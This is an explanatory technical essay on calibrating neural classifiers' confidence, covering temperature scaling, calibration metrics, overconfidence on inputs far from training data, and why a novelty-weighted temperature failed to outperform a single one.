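# Should confidence calibration depend on how far an input lies from the training data?

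## What is calibration, and what does a single temperature do?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and with each label they output a confidence, which is the estimated probability that the label is right. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the label is right. If a well-calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them are correct.

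Calibration matters when someone acts on a model's confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car whose network cannot confidently tell whether something is blocking the road. The car should then rely more on its other sensors for braking. This fails if the network assigns 0.99 confidence to its mistakes. High accuracy doesn't prevent the problem, because a classifier can be badly calibrated at 95% accuracy and perfectly calibrated at 60%.

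Guo and colleagues found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in 100 classes, the average confidence of LeNet, an old five-layer design, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far higher than its accuracy. This happens partly because training can keep lowering the loss by raising the network's confidence, even after the network labels nearly every training example correctly. In one of their training runs, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse.

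### From logits to a corrected confidence

For each label the last layer of a network computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so that with *K* labels and logits *z*₁ to *z*ₖ the probability of label *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₖ)).

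The prediction is the label with the largest logit, which also gets the largest probability. That probability is the confidence. If three labels have logits 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The confidence is therefore 54.6/58.3, or 0.936.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 2 the logits in the example become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops to 0.736. At *T* = 3 it is 0.613. As *T* grows without limit, all the probabilities approach 1/*K*, and as *T* shrinks towards zero, the top probability approaches 1. Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, so the predicted label and the accuracy stay the same.

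To choose *T*, an engineer needs a calibration set of labelled examples that the network did not train on. The engineer runs the network on them, keeps the logits, and looks for the *T* that gives the lowest negative log likelihood (NLL). The NLL of one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the true label, and the NLL of a set is usually the average over its examples. As an artificial example, suppose that a calibration set holds 100 inputs and that the network gives the logits (4, 1, 0) for each. The true label is the first for 74 inputs, the second for 16 and the third for 10.

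| *T* | Probabilities of the three labels | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 0.946 |
| 2 | 0.736, 0.164, 0.100 | 0.746 |
| 3 | 0.613, 0.225, 0.162 | 0.783 |

At *T* = 1, mistakes incur a large loss, 4.07 for each of the ten inputs with the third label. Raising *T* to 3 reduces that to 1.82 but raises the loss on each of the 74 correct predictions from 0.07 to 0.49. The best value is very near 2, where the probabilities almost equal the observed frequencies. In a real calibration set, each input has its own logits, and one *T* must be chosen for all of them.

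Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the loss is a convex function of 1/*T*, so a simple search for the best *T* cannot get stuck in a false minimum. They also show that, at the best *T*, the average loss on the calibration set equals the average loss expected if the scaled probabilities were true. This equality holds only for the average over the whole set, so the probabilities may still fit particular parts of it poorly. If the network makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the loss keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, and the procedure pushes every confidence towards 1. This can happen by luck when the calibration set is small, and Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding any *T* below 1 to guard against it.

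Guo and colleagues used a single temperature to cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.53% to 1.26% for the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Matrix scaling, which replaces *T* with a full linear transformation of the logits and has on the order of *K*² numbers to fit, overfitted the calibration set and left a gap of 25.49%, worse than no correction at all. When they gave each label its own factor, the fitted factors were nearly equal, so the extra freedom added almost nothing. Temperature scaling beat or matched the other methods on most of the tasks they tried, though it very slightly increased the gap on a set of Reuters news articles, where the gap was already below 1%. In *Unsupervised Temperature Scaling*, Mozafari, Gomes and colleagues (2019) fitted moderate temperatures, between about 1.4 and 3.2, for eleven pairings of network and dataset.

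The 2017 paper is the origin of the standard method, and at the time its authors knew of no earlier use of a temperature for calibration. There was one. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same multiplier, 1/*T*, to test whether a set of yes-or-no probabilities was calibrated. A fitted multiplier of 1 meant that it was; a multiplier below 1 meant that the probabilities "vary too much", which is overconfidence. In 1999 John Platt fitted a slope and an offset to the scores of an earlier kind of classifier, and temperature scaling is a pared-down version of Platt's method for many labels. The widely used software library Scikit-learn now includes it. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, still describe it as the most widely used way to correct a trained model's confidence,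 although they go on to criticise it for rescaling everything uniformly. (Chatbots have a "temperature" too. The arithmetic is the same, but there a user or developer usually sets it by hand to make the text more or less varied, and nobody fits it to labelled data.)

### Three ways to score a confidence

The gap in those results is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence; Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. In each bin they take the difference between the accuracy and the average confidence, ignore its sign, and then average over the bins, weighting each by its share of the predictions:

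ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*n*) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in bin *m* and *n* the total.

NLL is used to set *T* and also to score predictions on test data. The third common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. It is the sum, over all labels, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for the true label, 0 for the others). With logits (4, 1, 0) and *T* = 1, the Brier score is 0.007 if the first label is right and 1.84 if the third is. The Brier score can't exceed 2, but NLL has no upper limit, so a few extremely confident mistakes can dominate it.

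NLL and the Brier score are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. ECE is not, and it can be excellent for a forecast that is nearly useless. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, demonstrated this with a popular image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They gave every prediction the same confidence, about 0.85, which was the network's accuracy on 10,000 calibration images. ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, far below the 2.59% that temperature scaling reached. The predicted labels were unchanged, but the confidences no longer distinguished safe predictions from doubtful ones. Both proper scores got worse. NLL rose from 0.65 to 1.45, where temperature scaling had lowered it to 0.57, and the Brier score rose from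 0.227 to 0.275. The rise in NLL overstates the harm a little, because Chidambaram and Ge spread the leftover probability evenly over the other 999 labels. Whenever the prediction was wrong, the true label had a probability of only about 0.00015, and those mistakes account for most of the 1.45. The rise in the Brier score is the fairer measure of the harm.

Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, found a milder version of this problem in a published comparison of recalibration methods. The comparison measured only calibration error, and the method that looked best did reduce miscalibration sharply. But on CIFAR-100 it also cut average accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3% and more than doubled the Brier score, which equals miscalibration minus discrimination (how well the probabilities separate one class from another) plus a term that depends only on how common each class is. Temperature scaling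 can't do that kind of damage because it doesn't change the predicted labels. Still, measuring miscalibration and discrimination separately matters for any method that changes confidence by different amounts for different inputs, since such a method could improve discrimination while ECE barely changes, or the reverse.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that it is sensitive to small test sets. Within a bin, overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others, so ECE can hide opposite errors on inputs far from the training data and inputs close to it. A better NLL does not guarantee a better ECE either. For one network on CIFAR-10, Mozafari and colleagues fitted a temperature of 3.2, which lowered NLL from 0.427 to 0.301 but left ECE at 6.0%.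 It is safest to look at ECE together with at least one proper score.

Definitions also vary between papers. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem (2018) use "Brier error" to mean the square root of the average squared error on the true label alone. They clip every probability to between 0.001 and 0.999 before computing NLL, which limits the loss from any single mistake to about 6.9. Their figures can be compared with one another, but not with the Brier scores and NLLs of other papers.

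### Familiar inputs, unfamiliar inputs and the question of *T*(*x*)

Everything so far relies on Guo and colleagues' stated assumption that the training data, the calibration set and the inputs the classifier receives in use all come from the same distribution. In practice they often don't. The developers of a face recogniser may have few photographs of children, and users may give a plant recogniser photographs of species that don't grow where its developers live. A recent survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), calls temperature scaling a strong baseline that takes almost no extra work, but adds that it does not by itself make confidence reliable once the data shift.

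Li and Hoiem sort inputs by how they relate to the training data. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell cats from dogs. A new photograph of a breed that was in the training data is a familiar input. A photograph of a breed that was not is unfamiliar, but "cat" or "dog" is still the right answer. Neither label applies to a photograph of a pizza, which is usually called a semantic out-of-distribution input. An input can also be unfamiliar without showing a new subtype. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of street scenes at night, for a system that learned from daytime pictures. Some papers use "out-of-distribution" for both unfamiliar inputs and semantic out-of-distribution inputs.

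"Calibrated" means something different for pizzas than for an unseen breed of dog. The classifier is right about the unseen breed some fraction of the time, and its confidence can match that fraction. It is never right about pizzas, so the matching confidence would be zero, but a softmax over two labels gives a top probability of at least 0.5 at any temperature. The most we can ask is that the confidence be low or that some other mechanism reject the input.

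For unfamiliar inputs that do have a right label, the open question is whether *T* should stay constant or become a function *T*(*x*) of the input *x*, rising with a novelty score, which is any number meant to measure how unfamiliar an input is. Li and Hoiem tried the simplest form,

*T*(*x*) = *T*₀ + *T*₁ · novelty(*x*),

and Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, later built a temperature out of distances to the training examples. (A temperature can also vary with the input without any reference to novelty, for instance when a second network computes it from the logits.) As long as *T*(*x*) is positive, the predicted labels still don't change. And if *T*₁ is zero the formula reduces to ordinary temperature scaling, so the best-fitting *T*(*x*) can never do worse than a constant on the calibration set itself. Whether it does better on new inputs is a matter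 for experiment.

A network might give the same logits, (4, 1, 0), for two photographs, one of a familiar kind and one of an unfamiliar kind. A constant temperature of 2 gives both a confidence of 0.736, and any other constant would also give them equal confidence. A novelty-weighted temperature *T*(*x*) might be 2 for the first and 3 for the second, giving confidences of 0.736 and 0.613. This is an improvement only if the network is right less often on unfamiliar photographs than on familiar ones *with the same logits*. Lower accuracy on unfamiliar inputs would not by itself justify a higher temperature, because their logits may already be closer together, and this may lower the confidence by the right amount. The case for *T*(*x*) therefore depends on whether overconfidence grows with distance from the training data.

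## Are models more overconfident on inputs far from their training data?

Image classifiers are usually more overconfident on inputs far from their training data. They make more mistakes on these inputs but also tend to be less confident about them, so lower accuracy alone doesn't show overconfidence. A fair test must compare distant and nearby inputs at the same stated confidence and check whether the classifier is right less often on the distant ones.

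### Matching inputs by confidence

Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, ran this test on 504 ImageNet classifiers. They measured distances between the features of images, which are the numbers that a network computes for an input just before its last layer turns them into logits. For each input *x* they found the ten nearest neighbours and defined the proximity of *x* as

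*D*(*x*) = exp(−(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₁₀)/10),

where *d*₁ to *d*₁₀ are the distances to those neighbours. The exponential squeezes the average distance into a range from 0 to 1, with 1 the closest. An average distance of 0.5 gives a proximity of 0.61, and an average distance of 2 gives 0.14. The neighbours come from held-out validation images and not from the training images, because an engineer has the validation images at hand when calibrating. Both sets come from the same distribution, so low proximity marks a sparse region either way.

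A network has *proximity bias* if its accuracy at a given confidence depends on proximity. To test for this, Xiong and colleagues sorted the images into five equal groups by proximity and kept only the highest and the lowest. They drew 10,000 images from the high-proximity group and paired each with a low-proximity image of similar confidence, then repeated the process starting from the low-proximity group. They discarded any pair whose confidences differed by more than 0.05. The *bias index* is the network's accuracy on the high-proximity images minus its accuracy on the matched low-proximity images. It should be close to zero if the network has no proximity bias.

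Most of the networks had a bias index above zero, and in over 80% of them the difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Across 504 tests, about 25 would pass that threshold by chance even if no network were biased. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, and 72% of the networks still passed the stricter threshold.

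That is good evidence that the effect exists, but the effect could be small, because with up to 20,000 images on each side, a difference of about one percentage point is enough for significance. The matching may also add a little to the index, because high-proximity images generally have higher confidence and a tolerance of 0.05 can leave some of that difference in place. The 504 results are not independent, since all the networks classified the same photographs. The low-proximity images are also only mildly far from the training data. They are unusual photographs from ImageNet itself, more like a rare breed of dog than like the unseen breeds in Li and Hoiem's unfamiliar set.

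Temperature scaling barely changed the bias index. A large change was nearly impossible with only two labels, because two inputs with equal confidence before scaling also have equal confidence after it. With 1,000 labels this is only roughly true, but the index still changed little.

Overfitting may explain the bias. At low proximity, accuracy was 31.67 percentage points higher on training images than on validation images, compared with only 0.6 points at high proximity. So the network had largely memorised its unusual training images. The high confidence it learned on them can carry over to new images in the same sparse region, even when it misclassifies them. Xiong and colleagues offer this as a possible cause but did not test it, for example by training networks that overfit less.

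### How opposite errors cancel

ECE can miss proximity bias altogether. Xiong and colleagues give an example in which half the inputs lie in a dense region, where the network is right 90% of the time, and half in a sparse region, where it is right 50% of the time. The network assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every input, so they all fall in one confidence bin, where the average accuracy is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. ECE is therefore 0, even though the network is underconfident by 0.2 in the dense region and overconfident by 0.2 in the sparse region.

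Their remedy is the proximity-informed expected calibration error, or PIECE, which sorts predictions by proximity as well as by confidence before comparing confidence with accuracy. In the example,

PIECE = ½ · |0.9 − 0.7| + ½ · |0.5 − 0.7| = 0.2.

PIECE is never smaller than ECE, because splitting a bin can uncover errors that had cancelled out but can't reduce the total error. A proper score such as NLL would also have shown the problem. With two labels, stating 0.7 everywhere gives an average NLL of 0.611, while stating 0.9 in the dense region and 0.5 in the sparse one gives 0.509.

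Something similar happens with real data. Xiong and colleagues used a flexible method called multi-isotonic regression to correct the confidence of a large network trained on photographs, then tested it on 50,000 sketches of the same kinds of object. ECE was only 0.28%, but PIECE was 4.24%.

Some of that 4.24% is noise. PIECE splits each of 15 confidence groups into 10 proximity groups, so 50,000 sketches leave about 333 per bin. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that such small bins give more variable estimates. Even a perfectly calibrated network's accuracy in a bin of that size would typically differ from its confidence by one or two percentage points. PIECE uses the absolute value of each difference, so these chance errors don't cancel out. They are too small to explain 4.24%, but they matter a lot when PIECE is around 2%.

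Comparing PIECE with ECE can miss proximity bias. If a network is overconfident by 0.05 in dense regions and by 0.15 in sparse ones, the errors don't cancel, and PIECE and ECE can both be 0.10. The bias index would reveal this network's proximity bias.

### Better calibration overall, larger differences within

Proximity bias was larger in transformers than in convolutional networks of similar accuracy. (A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, while a transformer compares each patch with all the others.) This seems to conflict with a well-known earlier study, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021), which compared 180 models from 16 families and found that the newest designs were among the best calibrated. The best calibrated families were the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions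 nor the transformer's comparisons between patches. When the researchers blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted the test images, calibration got worse in these two families too, but more slowly than in the others.

The two findings are compatible because Minderer and colleagues measured the total error over a whole test set, while the bias index measures the difference between two parts of a test set. Four networks from the 2023 study show how the totals compare. All figures are percentages, measured on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

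| Network | ECE | PIECE | ECE after temperature scaling | PIECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| BeiT (a transformer) | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 8.7 | 8.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| MLP-Mixer | 10.9 | 11.0 | 5.2 | 5.9 |

The ViT has the lowest error even by PIECE, so its proximity bias is no reason to prefer the ResNet. Its PIECE of about 2% is close to what chance alone would produce with 25,000 test images. The MLP-Mixer in the table is the worst of the four before correction, although Minderer and colleagues had found MLP-Mixers to be among the best. Knowing a network's architecture evidently isn't enough to tell how well it is calibrated.

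Minderer and colleagues found that pretraining on more images improved a network's accuracy but not its calibration. They pretrained the same convolutional network on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and its expected calibration error (ECE) on ImageNet after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. More images might still improve calibration in regions where training data had been sparse, but an ECE over the whole test set doesn't show whether that happened.

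Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent networks (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) are *under*confident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 3.8% for an older, less accurate ViT. On corrupted images, the newer networks' accuracy fell, but so did their ECE. The corruption raised their confidence relative to their accuracy, which offset some of their underconfidence. The same relative rise appeared in every architecture, and it took the older networks from overconfident to extremely overconfident.

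So the premise of novelty-weighted calibration holds, but in a relative form. An underconfident network needs a temperature below 1 on familiar images to sharpen its predictions. The right temperature rises as the images become less familiar, but perhaps only back towards 1. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shifts, so a temperature above 1 would make its calibration worse there. A single temperature fitted on familiar images has the opposite problem, because it is too low for unfamiliar ones. For EVA, Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling left ECE 1.8 percentage points worse than no correction at the second-highest level of corruption, and 3.4 points worse at the highest.

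These comparisons rank images by corruption severity, which does not necessarily match distance in feature space. They also rely heavily on ImageNet. On four medical image datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of model generation.

### What happens very far away

There is also a mathematical argument for expecting overconfidence far from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

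Multiplying an input *x* by a growing number α moves it along a straight path. The regions are convex, so the path can't re-enter one it has left, and since there are finitely many, it eventually stays in one. From then on, each logit equals α times a fixed slope, plus a constant. Unless two labels tie for the largest slope, the gap between the largest logit and all the others grows without limit, and the confidence approaches 1. Hein and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every *x*, on the weak condition that no two labels have identical linear functions within a region.

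As an artificial example, suppose that three labels have slopes of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 and that the constants are zero. The confidence is 0.39 at α = 1, 0.84 at α = 10 and above 0.9999 at α = 50. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature of 2 has the same effect here as halving α, so the confidence still approaches 1, but at larger values of α.

A temperature that grows in proportion to the distance does better. With *T* = 1 + 0.1α, the confidence in the example never rises above 0.844. But the novelty score must be unbounded. A score between 0 and 1, like proximity, caps the temperature, so the confidence approaches 1 again as the distance grows.

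The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues tested whether this limit matters using a network trained on CIFAR-10. They scaled up each image of random noise until the network was 99.9% confident in its prediction, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they then forced the pixel values back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. So the network can be highly confident on valid images of noise, at least when they are constructed for that purpose.

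The results were less extreme for distant images that nobody had constructed to fool the network. Its average confidence was 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on plain noise. None of its labels apply to house numbers or noise, so its confidence on them was far too high, but it was still lower than on familiar images.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, argue that this fall in confidence is the normal pattern. They used eight datasets of images and text, with shifts that mostly left the correct label unchanged, such as added noise or drawings in place of photographs. The more easily a small separate model could tell the shifted data from the training data, the closer the network's predictions came to a constant. For a classifier, that constant is roughly how often each label occurs in the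 training data, so with ten equally common labels, confidence falls towards 0.1. The likely reason is that unfamiliar inputs produce features that poorly match the patterns the later layers respond to, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the constants built into the network largely determine its output.

The two results concern different ways of moving away from the training data. Multiplying an input makes its signal larger, whereas Kang and colleagues found that the shifts they studied tend to make the signal smaller inside the network. There were exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause mistakes.

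A network can show proximity bias even if its confidence falls on distant inputs, because its accuracy may fall faster. Xiong and colleagues found that both fell as proximity fell, and the gap between them widened. If confidence instead moved towards the base rates faster than accuracy fell, the network would become underconfident on distant inputs, and raising the temperature for them would be a mistake. Theory alone doesn't settle which happens for a given network and kind of shift.

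### When distance misleads

Even if overconfidence grows with distance on average, a novelty score can misjudge particular inputs, because some look new without being any harder to predict. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, built more than 700 tests using inputs that look new. In each test of one series, they removed every material containing a particular element from the training data and had models predict the formation energies of the removed materials. In 85% of these tests, the best model reached an *R*² above 0.95, where 1 means perfect prediction. It did poorly mainly on materials containing one of a few non-metals, such as hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

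The model received properties of each element, such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so a missing element usually had properties similar to those of elements it had seen. Li, Rubungo and colleagues found that in the space of these representations, the materials in most of the easy tests were well inside the region that the training data covered, while those in the hard tests were mainly outside it. This supports measuring novelty in a model's own representation instead of relying on human categories. However, the models were predicting quantities, and the tests measured accuracy, not confidence.

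In *Generalization is not a universal guarantee*, Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson (2025) tested more directly whether similarity to the training data predicts mistakes. They flipped, stretched, blurred and inverted images of handwritten digits, then scored how similar each image was to the training data. A separate classifier had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) of 0.99 on normal digits and 0.76 on the altered ones. When they removed the altered images with the lowest similarity scores, F1 on the rest rose to 0.90.

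This result supports *T*(*x*) less than it appears to, mainly because the experiment did not hold confidence fixed. Dissimilar images were harder to classify, as expected, but the classifier may already have been less confident about them by the right amount. The similarity score also combined distance to the nearest training examples with two other measures, one of which was a classifier's confidence, and the combination worked better than any single measure. Most altered images scored close to zero, so the filter must have discarded most of them.

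Schreyer and colleagues also found images that no similarity score of this kind can detect. For example, a 5 flipped upside down can look like a 2, and the system places it among the real 2s. They called such images "imposters" and removed them before calculating the improvement.

The same failure can occur without any flipping, because a network learns only the features it needs for its labels. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features that separate cats from vehicles don't separate cats from dogs, so the dogs' features fell among the cats'. A standard feature distance picked out the dogs with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None of the network's labels fit the dogs, but an unfamiliar input that does have a correct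 label could fall in the wrong group in the same way. The network would then be confidently wrong, and the input's novelty score would be low.

Differences irrelevant to the task can also inflate feature distance. When Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated the new images from the old, detection of images that fit none of the labels improved by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed the new images to find those directions, and the best directions for one set of new images made detection worse on others. An engineer who doesn't know what will be unusual about future inputs can't choose the directions in advance. These experiments measured detection, so the size of the effect on calibration may differ.

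Proximity measures how crowded an input's surroundings are but not where the input is. In *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2025) treat proximity bias as an established problem but criticise earlier work for focusing on density. They propose comparing a network's probabilities with the actual labels of each input's neighbours. A network could be overconfident in one sparse region and underconfident in another, and a temperature that depends only on proximity would lower its confidence in both.

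## Why did the first novelty-weighted temperature fail to beat a single one?

The first novelty-weighted temperature failed because Li and Hoiem fitted its novelty weight only on familiar images, where the novelty score predicted overconfidence too poorly to help. The fitted weight was usually zero, which reduces the method to ordinary temperature scaling. When they included unfamiliar images in the fitting, novelty weighting beat a single temperature.

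Lowering confidence according to a novelty detector was a new idea at the time. *Reducing Over-confident Errors Outside the Known Distribution* (2018), an early version of the study, presents it as one of two main proposals and mentions no earlier attempt. When the study appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2020, novelty weighting was one of several methods it compared.

### Four tasks with something held back

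Li and Hoiem built four tasks in which the unfamiliar images still had a correct label. For gender recognition, they trained on faces of people aged 18 to 59 and tested on younger and older faces as well. For telling cats from dogs, they held back 5 of 25 dog breeds and 3 of 12 cat breeds. The third task had four labels (mammals, birds, fishes, and reptiles with amphibians), and the training data left out half the kinds of animal under each label. The last task was to identify which of 20 kinds of object a photograph contained. The familiar photographs came from PASCAL VOC and the unfamiliar ones from MS COCO. Both collections drew on Flickr, so this shift was the mildest of the four.

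The main network was a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network that had already been trained to recognise places. Li and Hoiem then trained it on each task separately, ten times per task, and averaged the results. They used no unfamiliar images for training or choosing settings, because a developer usually can't know in advance how future inputs will differ.

The table gives the average NLL on the test images. The last column is for an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from ten networks.

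| Task | Familiar, uncorrected | Unfamiliar, uncorrected | Unfamiliar, one temperature | Unfamiliar, novelty-weighted | Unfamiliar, ensemble of calibrated networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.083 | 0.542 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.363 |
| Cat or dog | 0.053 | 0.423 | 0.295 | 0.297 | 0.229 |
| Animals | 0.326 | 1.128 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.772 |
| Objects | 0.086 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.123 |

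Part of the rise in NLL on unfamiliar images comes from more frequent mistakes. The uncorrected network misjudged the gender of 2.8% of familiar faces and 14.7% of unfamiliar ones. But its ECE also rose, from 0.013 to 0.109. Li and Hoiem also used their own measure, the error rate among predictions with confidence of at least 0.99, which should be below 1% for a calibrated network. It was 0.5% on familiar faces and 6.0% on unfamiliar ones. Because this measure compares predictions of nearly equal confidence, it is good evidence that the network was more overconfident on unfamiliar faces.

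A single temperature, fitted on familiar images, cut the NLL on unfamiliar faces by 26% and the error rate among the most confident predictions from 6.0% to 2.3%. It had almost no effect on the object task, where the network was already well calibrated.

### How the novelty score entered the temperature

For the novelty score, Li and Hoiem used ODIN, a detector that Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN works without retraining the network. It runs the network on an image and works out which way to shift each pixel to raise the top probability. It then shifts every pixel that way by a tiny amount, ε, and runs the network again. The score is the new top probability, computed at a very high temperature, often 1,000. A low score marks the image as novel.

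The high temperature here is unrelated to calibration, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that calibration uses a much lower one. At *T* = 1,000, every probability is close to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of labels. With two labels, the top probability is 0.501 if their logits differ by 4 and 0.502 if they differ by 8. These differences are tiny, but they still rank the images.

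Because the raw scores have such a small range, Li and Hoiem rescaled them. They mapped the 5th percentile of novelty on the training images to 0 and the 95th to 1, interpolated linearly between them, and clipped scores outside that range to 0 or 1. They used the rescaled score in the formula *T*(*x*) = *T*₀ + *T*₁ · novelty(*x*) and chose *T*₀ and *T*₁ by grid search, keeping the pair with the best result on the familiar validation images.

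As a side effect, clipping gives every image beyond the 95th percentile the same temperature, *T*₀ + *T*₁, whether it is a slightly odd photograph of an adult or a face unlike any in the training data.

### What the fit returned

Li and Hoiem report that the validation images usually gave *T*₁ = 0, and their detailed results fit this. On the gender and animal tasks, the ten-run averages for novelty weighting and the single temperature agree to five decimal places on every measure, so *T*₁ was presumably zero in every run. The two methods' results also matched when Li and Hoiem repeated the gender task with DenseNet-161, a much deeper network.

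On the other two tasks the results differ slightly, so *T*₁ must sometimes have been nonzero. For unfamiliar cats and dogs, novelty weighting lowered ECE from 0.060 to 0.057 but raised NLL from 0.295 to 0.297. The error rate among the most confident predictions also rose, from 2.2% to 2.4%. A likely reason is that a positive *T*₁ lets *T*₀ fall, which makes the network more confident about every image with a low novelty score, including unfamiliar images that the detector misses. These differences are too small to show which method is better.

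The ensemble did best overall. Its ten networks had the same training data and differed only in their random starting values and the randomness of training. Li and Hoiem calibrated each network with its own temperature and then averaged the probabilities. The networks mostly agree on familiar images but disagree more often on unfamiliar ones, and averaging then lowers the confidence. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, the average is 0.6. In effect, the ensemble lowers confidence more for unfamiliar images without needing any of them for calibration. Its error rate on unfamiliar faces was the same as a single network's (14.7%), so its lower NLL there came entirely from better probabilities. The ensemble needs ten times as much computation for every prediction.

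One method did beat the ensemble on unfamiliar faces, with less computation. Li and Hoiem trained a single network to imitate the ensemble, both on the training images and on unlabelled photographs of celebrities. Its NLL on those faces was 0.337, compared with the ensemble's 0.363. But the method did worse than a single temperature on cats and dogs, even on familiar breeds, so it was not a dependable replacement for the ensemble.

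### Why the weight stayed at zero

The reason *T*₁ stays at zero can be worked out from the loss. Suppose that an input has logits *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, that its true label is *y*, and that the softmax at temperature *T* gives the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ. Its NLL is

loss = −*z*ᵧ/*T* + ln(exp(*z*₁/*T*) + … + exp(*z*ₖ/*T*)).

Now define *r* as the true label's logit minus the average logit, with each label weighted by its probability:

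*r* = *z*ᵧ − (*p*₁*z*₁ + … + *p*ₖ*z*ₖ).

If the probabilities were right, *r* would be zero on average. When *r* is negative on average over some group of inputs, the true labels have lower logits than the probabilities imply, so the network is overconfident on that group. For example, with two labels whose logits differ by *g*, the average *r* equals *g* times (accuracy − confidence).

The derivative of the loss with respect to *T* is *r*/*T*². The best single temperature therefore makes the average of *r* over the calibration set zero, a condition Guo and colleagues also state.

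Suppose that we start from this best single temperature, with *T*₁ = 0, and raise *T*₁ slightly. Each input's temperature rises in proportion to its novelty, so the average loss changes at the rate

slope = average(novelty · *r*)/*T*₀².

Since *r* averages zero, the average of the product is the covariance of novelty and *r*, and

slope = Cov(novelty, *r*)/*T*₀².

A positive *T*₁ lowers the loss if this covariance is negative, meaning the network is more overconfident on inputs with higher novelty scores. If the covariance is zero, a small change in *T*₁ does not lower the loss. If it is positive, the best small change is to make *T*₁ negative, and a grid search without negative values would then return zero.

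All of these quantities come from the calibration set. If that set contains no children, the network's overconfidence on children's faces doesn't affect the fit, which depends on whether the novelty score separates more overconfident predictions from less overconfident ones *among adults*.

The familiar images also contained few mistakes from which to estimate the covariance. The validation set for gender was one of five parts of a collection of 15,699 faces, so it had about 3,100 faces if the parts were equal, and fewer after removing the unfamiliar ages. At an error rate of 2.8%, the classifier would get fewer than 90 of them wrong. A weak link between novelty and overconfidence could easily go undetected with so few mistakes, and a coarse grid would round a small best value of *T*₁ down to zero.

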